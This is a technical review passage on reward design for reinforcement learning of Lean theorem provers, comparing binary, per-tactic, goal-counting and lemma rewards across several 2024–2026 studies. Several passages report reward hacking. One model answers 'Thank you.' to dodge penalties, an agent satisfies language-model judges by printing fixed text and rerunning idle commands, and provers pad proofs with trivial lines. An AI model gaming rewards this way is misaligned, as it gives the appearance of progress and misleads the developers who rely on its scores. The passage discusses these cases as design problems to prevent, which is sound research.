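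The known remedies also apply to theorem provers. If accepted tactics score 1 and rejected ones 0, applying Clip with a threshold of 1 changes these rewards to 0 and −1, so padding a proof with accepted tactics earns nothing. But a proof that stops early, with goals still open, avoids every penalty, as did the model that replied "Thank you." to a mathematics problem. Cheng and colleagues solved this by including a reward for the correctness of the final result on a tenth of their problems. Lean can check the final result of every proof attempt, so a prover's developer never has to rely on step rewards alone.

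The objection about overhead is weak when Lean does the scoring, because Lean doesn't have to be retrained as the prover changes, and the run that checks the whole proof also returns the messages about its tactics. Rewarding usefulness would take more computation. To estimate directly how much each tactic improves the chance of success, developers would need to sample continuations. With eight continuations per tactic, 20 tactics per proof, and the 8,192 proofs that Ren and colleagues checked per iteration, that makes about 1.3 million continuations per iteration. Training a network to predict the estimates would take less computation, but the network would be a learned scorer, with the weaknesses that DeepSeek's researchers described.

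DeepSeek's judgement that PRMs weren't worth the computation also came from work on a very large model, the 671-billion-parameter base of DeepSeek-R1. The team's early attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters consistently failed to make progress on AIME, though a later run on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for the instruction-tuned version. The studies in which step rewards helped used models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, which may have had more to gain from extra guidance. Many provers are about that size, so DeepSeek's experience is weaker evidence against using step rewards with them than with a prover as large as DeepSeek-Prover-V2.

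## The case for rewarding each tactic that Lean accepts

When Lean checks a failed proof, it reports where the proof first went wrong, and a binary reward discards that report. Kim and Yun (ICLR 2026) built a reward that uses it. In place of a process reward model, they use Lean as a "symbolic process oracle", a source of step scores that follow from fixed logical rules. Developers who use a binary reward already run Lean on every proof, so the only added work is sorting and scoring the tactics.

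### Scoring the tactics

Lean parses a proof into a syntax tree, which records where each tactic begins and which error messages belong to it. Kim and Yun sort the tactics by starting position, which is the order in which the model wrote them. Every tactic then gets one of three scores:

- 1 if Lean accepts the whole proof
- d₁ = −0.05 if the proof fails and the tactic comes before the first error
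- d₂ = −0.10 if the proof fails and the tactic raises the first error or comes after it

Only a tactic in an accepted proof can score above zero. If a proof runs without errors but leaves a goal open, all its tactics score −0.05.

A rule called first-error propagation gives the lowest score to everything after the first error. Lean usually stops running a block of tactics at its first error, so the rest of the block raises no errors and would otherwise be treated as correct.

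Kim and Yun also argue that anything written after an error builds on an invalid beginning and so cannot be valid reasoning. That is too strong, because a proof can have independent branches. In this attempt at the "p and q" theorem, dots separate the two halves:

```lean
theorem swap (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p := by
  intro h
  constructor
  · exact h.1
  · exact h.1
```

The first half fails because `h.1` proves p, but the goal is q. Lean checks the second half separately and finds no error, but first-error propagation still gives that half −0.10.

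### From scores to advantages

The tactic scores supplement the binary reward. The scheme first computes the usual GRPO advantage for the whole proof from rewards of 1 and 0. It then computes a separate advantage for each tactic,

$$A_{\text{tactic}} = \varphi - m$$

where φ is the tactic's score and m is the share of proofs in the group that Lean accepted. Subtracting m adjusts for difficulty. On an easy theorem most attempts succeed, so m is high and a failed proof costs more. On a hard theorem it costs less.

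Every token in a proof gets the whole-proof advantage, and the first token of each tactic also gets the tactic advantage. In `exact h.2`, for example, only `exact` gets the tactic advantage.

In the earlier group of four proofs, Lean accepted one, and the whole-proof advantage was +1.73 for that proof and −0.58 for each failure. The tactic advantage is 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 in the successful proof. In the failed proofs, it is −0.05 − 0.25 = −0.30 before the first error and −0.10 − 0.25 = −0.35 from the first error on. Adding the two advantages gives +2.48 for the first token of each tactic in the successful proof. In the faulty proof that ends by repeating `exact h.2`, the total is −0.88 for `intro`, `constructor` and the first `exact`, and −0.93 for the last `exact`.

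The three sound tactics in the faulty proof thus receive less than the −0.58 that the binary reward gave them. The scheme gives them only 0.05 more than the faulty tactic. The value for `intro` differs by 3.36 between the successful proof and the faulty one.

The tactic advantages depend on how many of the four proofs succeed:

| Proofs accepted, out of 4 | Tactic in an accepted proof | Tactic before the first error | Tactic from the first error on |
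|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | −0.05 | −0.10 |
| 1 | +0.75 | −0.30 | −0.35 |
| 2 | +0.50 | −0.55 | −0.60 |
| 3 | +0.25 | −0.80 | −0.85 |
| 4 | 0 | none | none |

A tactic in a failed proof never gets a positive advantage, so the dense part of this reward is a graded penalty on failed proofs, even though Kim and Yun describe it as credit for verified steps.

When all four proofs fail, the whole-proof advantage is 0 and the tactic advantages are the only signal. The model can still learn from these advantages even though they are all penalties, because training responds to the differences between them. If, at the same point in a proof, the model sometimes writes a tactic that Lean accepts and sometimes one that Lean rejects, the accepted tactic gets the smaller penalty. Over many attempts, it should therefore become more likely and the rejected one less likely. A single update from four proofs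 is cruder, because it lowers the probability of every tactic the model wrote, including the sound ones. The prefix reward of Liu and colleagues acts more directly here, because it gives the good opening of a failed solution a positive advantage.

### Comparing versions of the scheme

Kim and Yun trained two provers, each with 7 billion parameters, on 10,000 examples drawn at random from a collection of 3.26 million. One was STP-Lean, which had been trained by self-play, in which a model proposes conjectures and tries to prove them. The other was the supervised version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, which they first trained on another 500,000 examples because it had written poor proofs during reinforcement learning.

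The models wrote at most 1,024 tokens of Lean, with no reasoning in words. If Lean took more than 15 seconds to check a proof, the proof counted as a failure and its tactics scored 0. Training took less than a day on four GPUs, so it is practical to try many versions of a reward.

The full scheme beat the binary reward in most settings. Kim and Yun also trained STP-Lean with altered versions of the scheme to find out which parts mattered. The table gives pass rates in percent, with standard deviations.

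| Version | MiniF2F-test, pass@32 | MiniF2F-test, pass@64 | ProofNet-test, pass@32 | ProofNet-test, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full scheme | 57.1 ± 0.8 | 59.2 ± 0.5 | 18.6 ± 0.3 | 19.0 ± 0.3 |
| Tactic advantage on every token | 56.3 ± 0.6 | 57.8 ± 0.7 | 18.1 ± 0.8 | 18.1 ± 0.8 |
| Tactic advantage on the last token | 56.7 ± 0.9 | 57.5 ± 0.6 | 17.2 ± 0 | 17.7 ± 0.5 |
| Tactic advantage on the first token and the most uncertain tokens | 56.4 ± 0.2 | 57.1 ± 0.5 | 17.9 ± 0.8 | 18.5 ± 0.3 |
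| No first-error propagation | 56.4 ± 0.9 | 58.2 ± 0.7 | 17.4 ± 0.3 | 18.3 ± 0.3 |
| Group mean not subtracted | 56.7 ± 0.2 | 57.4 ± 0.7 | 17.9 ± 0.3 | 18.3 ± 0.5 |
| Equal penalties, both −0.10 | 57.7 ± 0.2 | 58.7 ± 0.8 | 17.6 ± 0.6 | 18.1 ± 0.6 |
| d₂ = −0.50 instead of −0.10 | 57.0 ± 0.4 | 59.2 ± 0.5 | 17.6 ± 0.3 | 18.6 ± 0.8 |
| Each tactic credited with later scores too | 55.3 ± 0.4 | 57.5 ± 0.2 | 18.1 ± 0.3 | 18.6 ± 0.3 |

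The full scheme scores higher than its variants in 30 of 32 comparisons, with one tie and one loss. However, all 32 comparisons use the same four scores for the full scheme, so a lucky training run would have produced the same pattern. The standard deviations don't rule this out. They probably measure variation between repeated evaluations of one model, since Kim and Yun also give them for provers that they only evaluated. Two training runs with the same reward could differ by more.

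Most of the gaps are also below 2 points, which is fewer than five theorems on MiniF2F-test and fewer than four on ProofNet-test. If these scores guided the choice of design, part of the lead comes from picking the best of nine versions on the same benchmarks used to judge them.

### Where the signal falls

Kim and Yun attribute the advantage of the first token to the fact that it is usually a keyword such as `intro`, `apply` or `have`. They think the credit belongs there because the keyword settles the strategy and limits the goals that can follow. They also tried adding the 10% of tokens in each tactic where the model was least certain, on the theory that these mark forks in the reasoning, but this scored lower on every measure.

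Putting the advantage on every token changes both where it is applied and how many times, because a 20-token tactic then receives it 20 times. Comparing the first and last tokens is cleaner, since each tactic receives the advantage once either way. Putting it on the first token did better by 0.4 and 1.7 points on MiniF2F-test and by 1.4 and 1.3 points on ProofNet-test.

But the mistake isn't always in the keyword. The faulty proof that ends with `exact h.2` should have ended with `exact h.1`, so the extra penalty falls on `exact`, which was correct. A penalty on the last token would have hit the mistake. The last-token version may still do worse overall because the last token is often a closing bracket, where the model has little choice.

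The version with the lowest pass@32 on MiniF2F-test credited each tactic with its own score plus the scores of later tactics. This is the usual rule in reinforcement learning, and the step-score runs of Cheng and colleagues collapsed under it. Kim and Yun report that the rule made training unstable, which they attribute to the lack of a second network to estimate expected scores and reduce the noise. They also object that it can give a bad step positive credit when later scores are high, which makes no sense in a proof.

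Adding up their penalties this way creates another problem. The faulty proof has tactic scores of −0.05, −0.05, −0.05 and −0.10. A plain sum of each tactic's score and the later ones gives −0.25, −0.20, −0.15 and −0.10. The sound opening tactic gets the largest penalty and the faulty last tactic the smallest, the reverse of what the scores were meant to convey.

Removing the subtraction of the group mean lowered pass@64 on MiniF2F-test by 1.8 points. Kim and Yun say that the subtraction stabilises training. One likely reason is that, without it, every tactic in an accepted proof gets +1, however easy the theorem. When all four proofs succeed, the full scheme gives no signal, but the scheme without subtraction keeps strengthening tactics the model already uses reliably.

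Kim and Yun also varied how long Lean could spend on a proof. A 5-second limit gave the worst results, because even fairly simple proofs exceeded it and too few attempts returned a useful signal. Limits of 10 to 30 seconds did much better, with 15 the best overall. They suggest that 10 or 15 seconds sometimes beat 30 because discarding slow proofs steers the model towards short ones, which generalise better.

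### How much the verdicts on single tactics add

The version with equal penalties is the most informative of the eight. If both penalties are −0.10, a tactic's score depends only on whether Lean accepted the whole proof. The scheme still uses Lean's parser to find where each tactic starts, so it is essentially a binary reward with extra weight on the first token of each tactic. Comparing this version with the full scheme therefore shows how much the model gains from Lean's feedback on individual tactics.

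On MiniF2F-test, the equal-penalty version scored 0.6 points higher at pass@32 and 0.5 points lower at pass@64. On ProofNet-test, it scored 1.0 and 0.9 points lower, or about two theorems out of 186. Kim and Yun call the distinction between the two penalties essential, citing the inconsistent results without it. The results support a weaker conclusion, that the distinction may help a little on undergraduate mathematics and makes no clear difference on competition problems.

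The other tests of Lean's verdicts are not much stronger. Dropping first-error propagation lowered the scores by 0.7 to 1.2 points. Kim and Yun call this drop significant, but it is comparable to the standard deviations in some columns. Changing d₂ to −0.50 widened the gap between the penalties from 0.05 to 0.45, which should make the location of the first error count for much more. But the results were practically the same as with the full scheme on MiniF2F-test, and 1.0 and 0.4 points lower on ProofNet-test.

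Much of the full scheme's gain over an ordinary binary reward may therefore come from the extra weight on keywords. If so, a developer could get most of the gain without judging each tactic separately. Training the equal-penalty version, the full scheme and the ordinary binary reward several times each would show whether this is true.

Kim and Yun also compare individual proofs. One theorem, from the 1960 International Mathematical Olympiad, requires a proof that x < 45/8. Before this training, STP-Lean rearranged an assumption and called `nlinarith`, a tactic that searches for proofs of nonlinear inequalities, which failed. After training, the model assumed the opposite, proved an intermediate inequality and derived a contradiction, and Lean accepted the proof. Kim and Yun think this suggests that the model had learned to avoid invalid tactics, though they describe such examples as anecdotal.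 The comparison is with the starting model, so a model trained on the binary reward might have found the same proof.

### What the method leaves open

Kim and Yun acknowledge that the fixed scores d₁ and d₂ worked but were somewhat sensitive to the choice of model and dataset. They tested different penalties only on STP-Lean, where they describe the results as robust. MiniF2F-test scores barely changed between settings, but pass@32 on ProofNet-test was one point lower for both alternatives. A developer using another model would probably have to tune the penalties again.

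Kim and Yun motivate the scores with potential-based reward shaping, a way of adding step rewards that, under certain conditions, doesn't change which policy is best. They use it only to interpret their scheme and don't claim the scheme is guaranteed to preserve the best policy.

They study provers that write Lean directly, and leave open how to design fine-grained rewards for provers that first reason at length in words. The scheme could still score the tactics in such a prover's final code. But the first token of a tactic is supposed to capture the choice of strategy, and the prover may already have made that choice while reasoning.

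Kim and Yun also did not compare their scores with those of a process reward model, explaining that such models depend on reasoning in ordinary language and on large sets of labelled steps, which did not exist for Lean. The lack of labels looks like a smaller obstacle than they suggest, because a developer could adapt the automatic labelling of Gao and colleagues to Lean, though this would take a lot of computation.

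Ji, Tan and colleagues (2026) also write, in *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification*, that scaling up Lean provers with reinforcement learning or search requires process reward models, which are learned scorers of proof steps.

*LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean to supervise a verifier that scores proofs in ordinary language. The verifier reads a theorem and a proof in numbered steps, labels each step as correct or incorrect, and gives a verdict on the whole proof. When the proof contains an error, the reward for the labels is the share of correct steps that the verifier recognised multiplied by the share of incorrect steps that it recognised, so giving every step the same label makes this reward zero. The labels make up 70% of the total reward and the verdict 30%. A scorer of this kind might one day judge reasoning that Lean cannot check, though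 a prover could learn to exploit it, as with any neural scorer.

### Valid steps that lead nowhere

Kim and Yun themselves examine a failed proof that shows the clearest limit. The theorem, `imo_2019_p1` in MiniF2F, states that if a function f from the integers to the integers satisfies f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b)) for all a and b, then f is zero everywhere or has the form f(z) = 2z + c.

The model substituted nine pairs of small numbers for a and b, such as 0 and 1, and simplified the resulting equations. It then called `omega`, a tactic for linear arithmetic on integers. This raised the first error, because `omega` can't handle an unknown function or statements beginning "for all". The fourteen tactics before `omega` were all valid, but none was of much use.

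Under the scheme, `omega` scores −0.10 and each of the 14 earlier tactics scores −0.05. Kim and Yun write that the method does not penalise the earlier steps, which is nearly right when the whole group fails. With one success in the group, the advantage is −0.35 for `omega` and −0.30 for each earlier tactic, so the useless steps receive almost the full penalty. But a good step in a failed proof would receive the same penalty.

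A good step would have looked much like the model's. Substituting a = 0 and b = n + 1 gives f(0) + 2f(n + 1) = f(f(n + 1)), and substituting a = 1 and b = n gives f(2) + 2f(n) = f(f(n + 1)). The right-hand sides are equal, so f(n + 1) − f(n) is constant and f is linear. In Lean, each substitution would be a `have` line, such as `have h_1 := h 0 (n + 1)`. The model wrote `have h_1 := h 0 0`. Lean accepts both lines, and since both begin with `have`, the tactic advantage would fall on the same token in each. The important choice is which values to substitute, and those tokens come later in the line, where only the whole-proof advantage applies.

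### Other uses of step penalties

Some systems that do not prove theorems also penalize individual steps. *Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains agents to fix software and carry out tasks in a computer terminal. The system uses Lean to state what each stage of the work should achieve. Language models translate the agent's plan into these conditions and judge the ones that code cannot check.

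A successful attempt earns +1 and a failed one −1. Each stage adds or subtracts 0.5 if the attempt succeeded and 0.2 if it failed, and any step that matches a list of worthless actions gets −1 or less. These extra rewards apply only to groups in which no attempt succeeded or at least 75% did, where Wang and colleagues consider the outcome a less stable guide.

Wang and colleagues compared this stage reward with a binary one on Qwen-3.5-9B. On software tasks, the binary run improved for about 15 training steps but fell back to roughly its starting level by step 20, while the stage-reward run improved throughout its 30 steps. On terminal tasks, the binary run fluctuated and improved slowly, and the stage-reward run passed the binary run's best score within the first 30 of 80 steps. The comparison supports the general case for denser rewards, but Wang and colleagues also changed the algorithm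 to compare steps within the same stage of the work instead of whole attempts, so the difference can't be credited to the reward alone.

Their test of the penalty for worthless steps is more relevant to provers. When they repeated the software training without it, the score on SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues, fell from 56.0% to 49.4%. The agent had learned to satisfy the language-model judges by printing fixed text and rerunning commands that changed nothing. Repeated commands rose to 66.8% above the untrained model's level, whereas with the penalty they almost disappeared. A prover could similarly pad a proof with lines such as `have h1 : True := trivial`. Kim and Yun have no rule against such lines, and each one scores 1 in an accepted proof. A rule against the most obvious cases would be easy to write, but it wouldn't catch the nine substitutions in `imo_2019_p1`.

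*Peano Player* penalises failure much more heavily. It criticises earlier methods for giving a failed tactic only a minor penalty and letting the model carry on, a description that fits a score of −0.10 beside a reward of 1. Its prover sees the current goals before every tactic, and the first failed tactic ends the attempt with a penalty as large as the reward for a finished proof. A model that writes the whole proof at once gets no feedback as it writes, so it can't stop at the first failed tactic.

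## Step rewards in provers that choose one tactic at a time

Lean checks each tactic as a step prover builds a proof. Developers of whole-proof models have to recover the result for each tactic from the finished text, as Kim and Yun do.

A step prover also needs some step-level signal to guide its search through a tree whose branches are valid tactics. Some branches are alternatives, and the prover needs to close only one of them. Others are parts of a split goal, such as the two halves that `constructor` leaves, and the prover must close them all. The search program has to keep choosing which unfinished branch to extend, long before Lean can check the whole proof.

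A prover that chooses one tactic at a time can still be trained with a binary reward. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes the typical reward as a success signal for completed proofs, and says developers then pair the trained model with a tree search. LeanListener and AlphaProof instead define a reward for each tactic. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 is trained with a binary reward but uses Lean's step-by-step feedback in the search.

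### LeanListener: a reward for closing goals

Rajaee, Pratik and colleagues (2025), in *Local Look-Ahead Guidance via Verifier-in-the-Loop for Automated Theorem Proving*, started from ReProver, a step prover that learned by imitating human proofs. Many of its failures came from tactics that had syntax errors or did not apply to the current goals. Each such tactic wastes a place in the search and some of Lean's time. LeanListener is ReProver trained further with GRPO, using a reward that depends on Lean's response to a single tactic.

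An invalid tactic earns 0. A valid tactic that changes the number of open goals from g to g′ earns

$$r = 2\ln\left(1 + e^{(g - g')/2}\right)$$

This is always positive, so every valid tactic earns more than any invalid one. Closing a goal earns 1.95, leaving the number of goals unchanged earns 1.39, and splitting one goal into two earns 0.95.

The training program goes through human proofs from the LeanDojo Benchmark, a collection of Lean theorems. At each point in a proof, the model proposes eight tactics, and the program adds the human's tactic if it is missing. Lean runs each tactic separately, and GRPO compares their rewards. The program moves on to the next point in the human proof, whatever the model proposed. Training took 10,000 steps and about 40 days of computing on one A100 graphics processor.

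LeanListener's reward doesn't depend on whether the model finishes a proof, so training needs no search and no complete proof attempts. Comparisons within a group are also cleaner than in whole-proof training, because all the tactics in a LeanListener group respond to the same goals, whereas the proofs in one of Kim and Yun's groups share only the theorem.

The weakness is that the reward looks only one step ahead. Suppose the goal is "q and p", and the model proposes four tactics:

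| Proposed tactic | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| `exact ⟨h.2, h.1⟩` | 1.95 | +1.23 |
| `have h1 : True := trivial` | 1.39 | +0.44 |
| `constructor` | 0.95 | −0.17 |
| an invalid tactic | 0 | −1.50 |

Training on this group makes the pointless `have` line more likely and the sound `constructor` less likely. If five of the eight tactics are invalid, which is about ReProver's usual rate, the mean reward falls to 0.54 and `constructor` also becomes more likely, though by less than the `have` line. The bias against splitting goals therefore grows as the model learns to avoid invalid tactics.

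### What LeanListener gained

Rajaee and colleagues also trained ReProver with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer one of two answers, in this case a valid tactic over an invalid one. The signal was therefore binary but applied to single steps. In the offline version, the original ReProver supplied all the tactics in advance. In the online version, as in LeanListener's own training, the program updated the tactic-proposing model every 50 steps. The table gives percentages, and the last column shows the share of theorems proved in one search.

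| Model | Valid tactics among top 8 | States with no valid tactic | Theorems proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReProver | 40.77 | 12.74 | 52.76 |
| Offline DPO | 37.75 | 29.10 | 33.18 |
| Online DPO | 44.75 | 11.88 | 50.85 |
| LeanListener (online GRPO) | 51.01 | 7.44 | 53.21 |

LeanListener writes many more valid tactics than ReProver, but the share of theorems it proves is only 0.45 percentage points higher. On a harder test set, meant to require library facts absent from the training proofs, the gain is 0.25 points, from 40.86% to 41.11%. Rajaee and colleagues give no measure of random variation for either result, so both gains could be noise.

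In the online DPO run, the share of valid tactics rose by four percentage points compared with the starting model, but the share of theorems proved fell by 1.9 points. Rewarding validity may therefore not help a model prove more theorems.

Rajaee and colleagues credit LeanListener's lead over the DPO runs partly to the finer reward, but the training algorithm also changed. They suspect that the DPO pairs accidentally linked a tactic's length to its validity, which taught the model to write long tactics. Offline DPO raised the average length from 22 tokens to 111. They report no GRPO run that gave 1 for a valid tactic and 0 for an invalid one, which would have shown whether counting goals helps, and no run with a reward for finishing the proof.

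The evidence for faster proving is better. With a limit of ten minutes per theorem, the two provers prove similar numbers of theorems, but LeanListener takes up to 20% less time, as one would expect if Lean spends less time rejecting tactics. LeanListener's proofs also tend to be shorter. LeanListener failed on only one of the theorems that ReProver had proved in one step, but it failed more often on those that needed several steps. Rajaee and colleagues suggest training with a longer look-ahead.

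### AlphaProof: a cost for every tactic

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind system that proved three problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Its 3-billion-parameter network reads the current goals and outputs tactics to try, along with a value that estimates how far the proof is from complete. The tactics and the value guide a tree search adapted from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go.

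AlphaProof gives a reward of −1 for each tactic. The return from a state is the sum of these rewards until the proof is finished, so shorter proofs have higher returns. When a goal splits into independent parts, AlphaProof uses the lowest return among them, which is the return of the longest branch. Kripner and Straka's reward for shallow proofs is based on the same idea.

When a tactic splits a goal into parts, Hubert and colleagues use the minimum of the parts' returns because it encourages the prover to choose parts of similar difficulty. They call adding the returns "a natural alternative", which would minimise the total number of tactics. Suppose two ways of splitting a goal both leave ten tactics to write, five and five in one case and one and nine in the other. The sum is −10 for both, but the minimum is −5 for the even split and −9 for the uneven one.

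The search converts the estimated number of remaining tactics, n, into a score of γⁿ⁻¹, where γ is 0.99 according to the supplement to Hubert and colleagues' paper. A state one tactic from the end scores 1, and one thirty tactics away scores about 0.75. When a goal splits into parts, the search favours the part that looks hardest, since work on the easy parts is wasted if the hard one has no proof.

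AlphaProof discards failed attempts and trains the network to reproduce the tactics in proofs and disproofs that Lean has verified, mixed with 10% human examples. Only the value output learns from the returns, so the −1 per tactic, unlike the rewards in GRPO, influences the choice of tactics only indirectly, by helping to determine which proofs the search finds.

With this design, a plain binary reward would not work without other changes. Every state in the training data lies on a successful proof, so if success earned a reward of 1, every state would have a return of 1. The value output would learn to predict 1 everywhere, which would be useless for guiding a search. To train it on a binary reward, the developers would have to keep some failed attempts. AlphaProof's use of a penalty for each tactic is therefore not evidence that its developers found binary rewards inferior.

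Hubert and colleagues also do not test the question directly. The text of the article and its supplement report no run with a reward given only at the end, and none with the summed return. AlphaProof scored 96.3% on a corrected MiniF2F-test with two minutes of computing per problem on one TPU, Google's AI chip. But its main training also used about 80 million formal problems and 80,000 TPU-days, and how much the reward contributed to the result is unknown.

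The effect of a per-tactic penalty also depends on what counts as one tactic. In the supplement, AlphaProof proves an inequality from the 2020 Olympiad in only two tactics. The first contains five calls to `linarith`, a tactic for linear arithmetic, but the reward counts it as one step. A prover can therefore lower its step count by putting more work into each line. As a partial safeguard, when two tactics lead to the same state, AlphaProof's search keeps the one with the lower combined score for text length and running time. Without a run that used a different reward, there is no way to tell whether the per-tactic penalty caused this dense style.

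### DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5: dense signals in the search only

DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 writes whole proofs and learned from a binary reward, but Xin and colleagues also built a search that uses Lean's feedback on individual tactics. The model writes a complete proof. If Lean finds an error, the search cuts the proof there and stores each valid tactic as a node in a tree. It then selects a node and gives the model the proof up to that tactic, with the current goals inserted as a comment. The model writes the rest, and this repeats until Lean accepts a proof or the budget runs out.

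Selecting a point is difficult because every attempt scores 0 in Lean until one completes the proof, which ends the search. Xin and colleagues add a bonus of 1 whenever an attempt reaches at least one state that is not yet in the tree. The search favours points that have recently earned bonuses and points it has rarely tried. It discounts older results because new states become harder to find as the tree grows.

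The tests of the parts of the search on MiniF2F-test all used the same trained model, so the differences can't come from training. Each budget is the number of times the model generates text per theorem.

| Method | 25,600 generations | 102,400 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Independent whole proofs, no search | 58.4 ± 0.5 | 60.2 |
| Search without the bonus | 58.2 ± 0.3 | 61.1 |
| Search with the bonus but no discounting | 58.6 ± 0.3 | 60.7 |
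| Search without showing the model the goals | 58.4 ± 0.3 | 61.1 |
| Full search | 59.6 ± 0.6 | 62.7 |

At the larger budget, the full search proves about six more theorems than independent sampling and four more than the search without the bonus. The bonus seems to help, though Xin and colleagues give no standard deviations at this budget. The full search's gain over independent sampling appears only at the larger budget; with 3,200 generations, the full search scores 55.0% and independent sampling 54.9%.

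The bonus rewards novelty, whether or not the new state is closer to a finished proof. The line `have h1 : True := trivial` can earn it because adding a useless assumption creates a new state. Such a crude signal is much safer in a search than in training. In a search, it wastes some generations, but the search still returns only proofs that Lean accepts, and the model doesn't change. If developers put the same bonus into the training reward, the model would learn to write such lines.

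Xin and colleagues suggest training a critic, a model that judges incomplete proofs, so that the search can abandon poor branches. The critic would also turn the single verdict on a whole proof into step-by-step changes in value, as AlphaProof's value output could. Developers could use those changes as a dense training reward, but the prover might exploit the critic because it is a learned scorer.

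### What carries over to whole-proof provers

Xin and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whole-proof provers, because their model writes whole proofs. They show that such a prover can benefit from step-level signals without any change to its training reward. But the benefit took tens of thousands of generations per theorem, far more than the 32 or 64 attempts in most comparisons of training rewards.

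LeanListener's reward would be harder to transfer to a whole-proof model. ReProver receives the true goals before it writes each tactic, so a reward for that tactic trains it to respond to those goals. A whole-proof model's tactic may fail because the model predicted the goals incorrectly several lines earlier. The goal-counting reward of Ji and colleagues applied only to proofs that Lean had accepted, so neither experiment shows how rewarding closed goals in failed attempts would affect a whole-proof model.

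Pass rates of step provers and whole-proof provers are also hard to compare. Kim and Yun compare their 59.2% at pass@64 on MiniF2F-test with 58.5% for search-based provers, but they caution that the budgets differ in kind. Theirs is measured in whole proofs, while a search budget is measured in tree expansions or calls to Lean. A step prover with a dense reward could therefore score higher than a whole-proof prover with a binary one because of its search, its value estimates or its larger budget, even if the reward contributed nothing.

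## The case for adding a second reward to the verified-proof reward

Developers can keep Lean's check of the whole proof as the main reward and add a second reward for qualities the check doesn't measure. With that check alone, a verified proof earns the same reward whether or not it follows the model's plan, and whether it takes three lines or thirty. An attempt that proves a useful lemma, a smaller result on the way to the theorem, earns nothing if the theorem remains unproved. A second reward can teach the model these distinctions while the check remains the main reward. However, the model may learn to pursue mainly the second reward, so each design also needs a limit on it.

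### Following the plan

In its reasoning mode, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 writes an argument in ordinary language, then a Lean sketch, then the complete proof. The sketch states a series of lemmas as `have` lines, each ending in `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof. The complete proof should contain the same lemmas with real proofs.

The model learned this pattern from a few hundred synthetic examples. To make them, Ren and colleagues collected theorems that a 7-billion-parameter prover could not prove as a whole. DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model, broke each theorem into lemmas, and the small prover then proved the lemmas one by one.

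During reinforcement learning, the finished proofs often departed from the sketch. Ren and colleagues therefore added a consistency reward early in training that penalized proofs for leaving out any planned lemma. They write that this improved accuracy, especially on complex theorems that take several steps of reasoning.

One plausible explanation is that the penalty makes the quality of the plan matter. On MiniF2F-test, the largest model writes about 6,750 tokens per attempt when it reasons first and about 760 when it writes only the proof, so most of its output is reasoning that Lean never checks. If the proof ignores the plan, good and bad plans lead to the same reward, and training teaches the model little about planning. A proof that has to use the planned lemmas will fail if the plan is bad.

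The consistency reward also penalizes the model for dropping a planned lemma that is false. The model should drop such a lemma, because no verified proof can contain it unless the theorem's assumptions contradict each other.

Including every lemma also doesn't guarantee that the plan did any work. One of the sample outputs concerns a problem from the 1992 International Mathematical Olympiad, about integers 1 < p < q < r for which (p − 1)(q − 1)(r − 1) divides pqr − 1. The sketch has four lemmas:

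| Planned lemma | Its proof in the finished code |
|---|---|
| p ≥ 2 | one line |
| q ≥ 3 | a few lines |
| r ≥ 4 | a few lines |
| (p, q, r) is (2, 4, 8) or (3, 5, 15) | several hundred lines |

The last lemma is the theorem's conclusion. The finished proof includes all four lemmas, so it should earn the full consistency reward, but the sketch separates out only the easy parts. The model's plan in words was better. It introduced the quotient k, showed that k is at most 3 and treated the three values separately, but none of these steps became a lemma in the sketch.

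Ren and colleagues publish no numbers to support the claim about accuracy, and their results include no model trained without the penalty. They do not give the size of the penalty or say when it ended, and their training details mention only rewards of 1 and 0. The largest model scores 82.4% at pass@32 with reasoning and 73.8% without, but this gap does not isolate the effect of the penalty, because the two modes also differ in training data and only the reasoning mode went through this reinforcement learning.

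### Credit for lemmas in a failed attempt

A developer can also reward lemmas. *Formal Theorem Proving by Rewarding LLMs to Decompose Proofs Hierarchically* (Dong, Mahankali and Ma, 2024) does this in Isabelle, another proof assistant. Its 7-billion-parameter model can state a new lemma in the middle of a proof, use it immediately, and then prove it in a separate attempt. That attempt may propose further lemmas, so a complete proof forms a tree with the theorem at its root.

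Isabelle first checks each proof assuming its proposed lemmas are true. A proof that passes is locally correct. It is globally correct if the model has also proved all the lemmas it depends on. Each globally correct proof receives a reward of 1, even if the original theorem remains unproved.

If the model proposes two lemmas for a theorem and proves only the second, a reward for the whole theorem is 0. The lemma reward gives 1 for the proof of the second lemma, so the model learns something from a theorem that is still too hard for it.

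Unlike the tactic scores of Kim and Yun, this reward needs no judgement about partial progress, because each lemma is a small theorem that Isabelle checks completely. Its weakness is that the model chooses which lemmas to state. Dong and colleagues therefore discard any example in which a proposed lemma directly implies the theorem, for instance by restating it. They also remove lemmas that the proof doesn't need. The first filter would reject the fourth lemma in the DeepSeek sketch.

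The training weight is less strict than the reward. A locally correct proof of h tokens that uses lemmas l₁ to l_k receives the weight

$$w = \gamma^{h} \prod_{i=1}^{k} V(l_i)$$

where V is a neural network's estimate of the chance that the model can prove a lemma, and γ is slightly below 1, so shorter proofs count for more. If the estimates for two lemmas are 0.5 and 0.8 and the length factor is 0.9, the proof that uses them gets a weight of 0.36, even if the model has proved neither. A proof that is not locally correct gets 0. The method thus relies on a learned scorer for part of its signal, although Isabelle still decides whether the argument from the lemmas to the theorem is valid.

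Dong and colleagues tested the model on about 4,300 theorems from the Archive of Formal Proofs, a library of Isabelle proofs, and on about 2,000 theorems from files submitted after April 2023. Training with lemma rewards raised the pass rate from the supervised model's 40.8% to 45.5% on the first set and from 36.5% to 39.5% on the second. These gains of roughly 200 and 60 theorems are less likely to be due to chance than a gain of four theorems on MiniF2F-test.

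Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the model proposed no lemmas, did not improve on the supervised model it started from. Dong and colleagues think the lemmas helped partly by supplying new material, since 37.7% of those the model proved in training were not in the original dataset. The two kinds of training differ both in how the model writes proofs and in what earns a reward, so the comparison shows only the combined effect of these differences. Dong and colleagues also found their method less robust when the test theorems differ from the training theorems.

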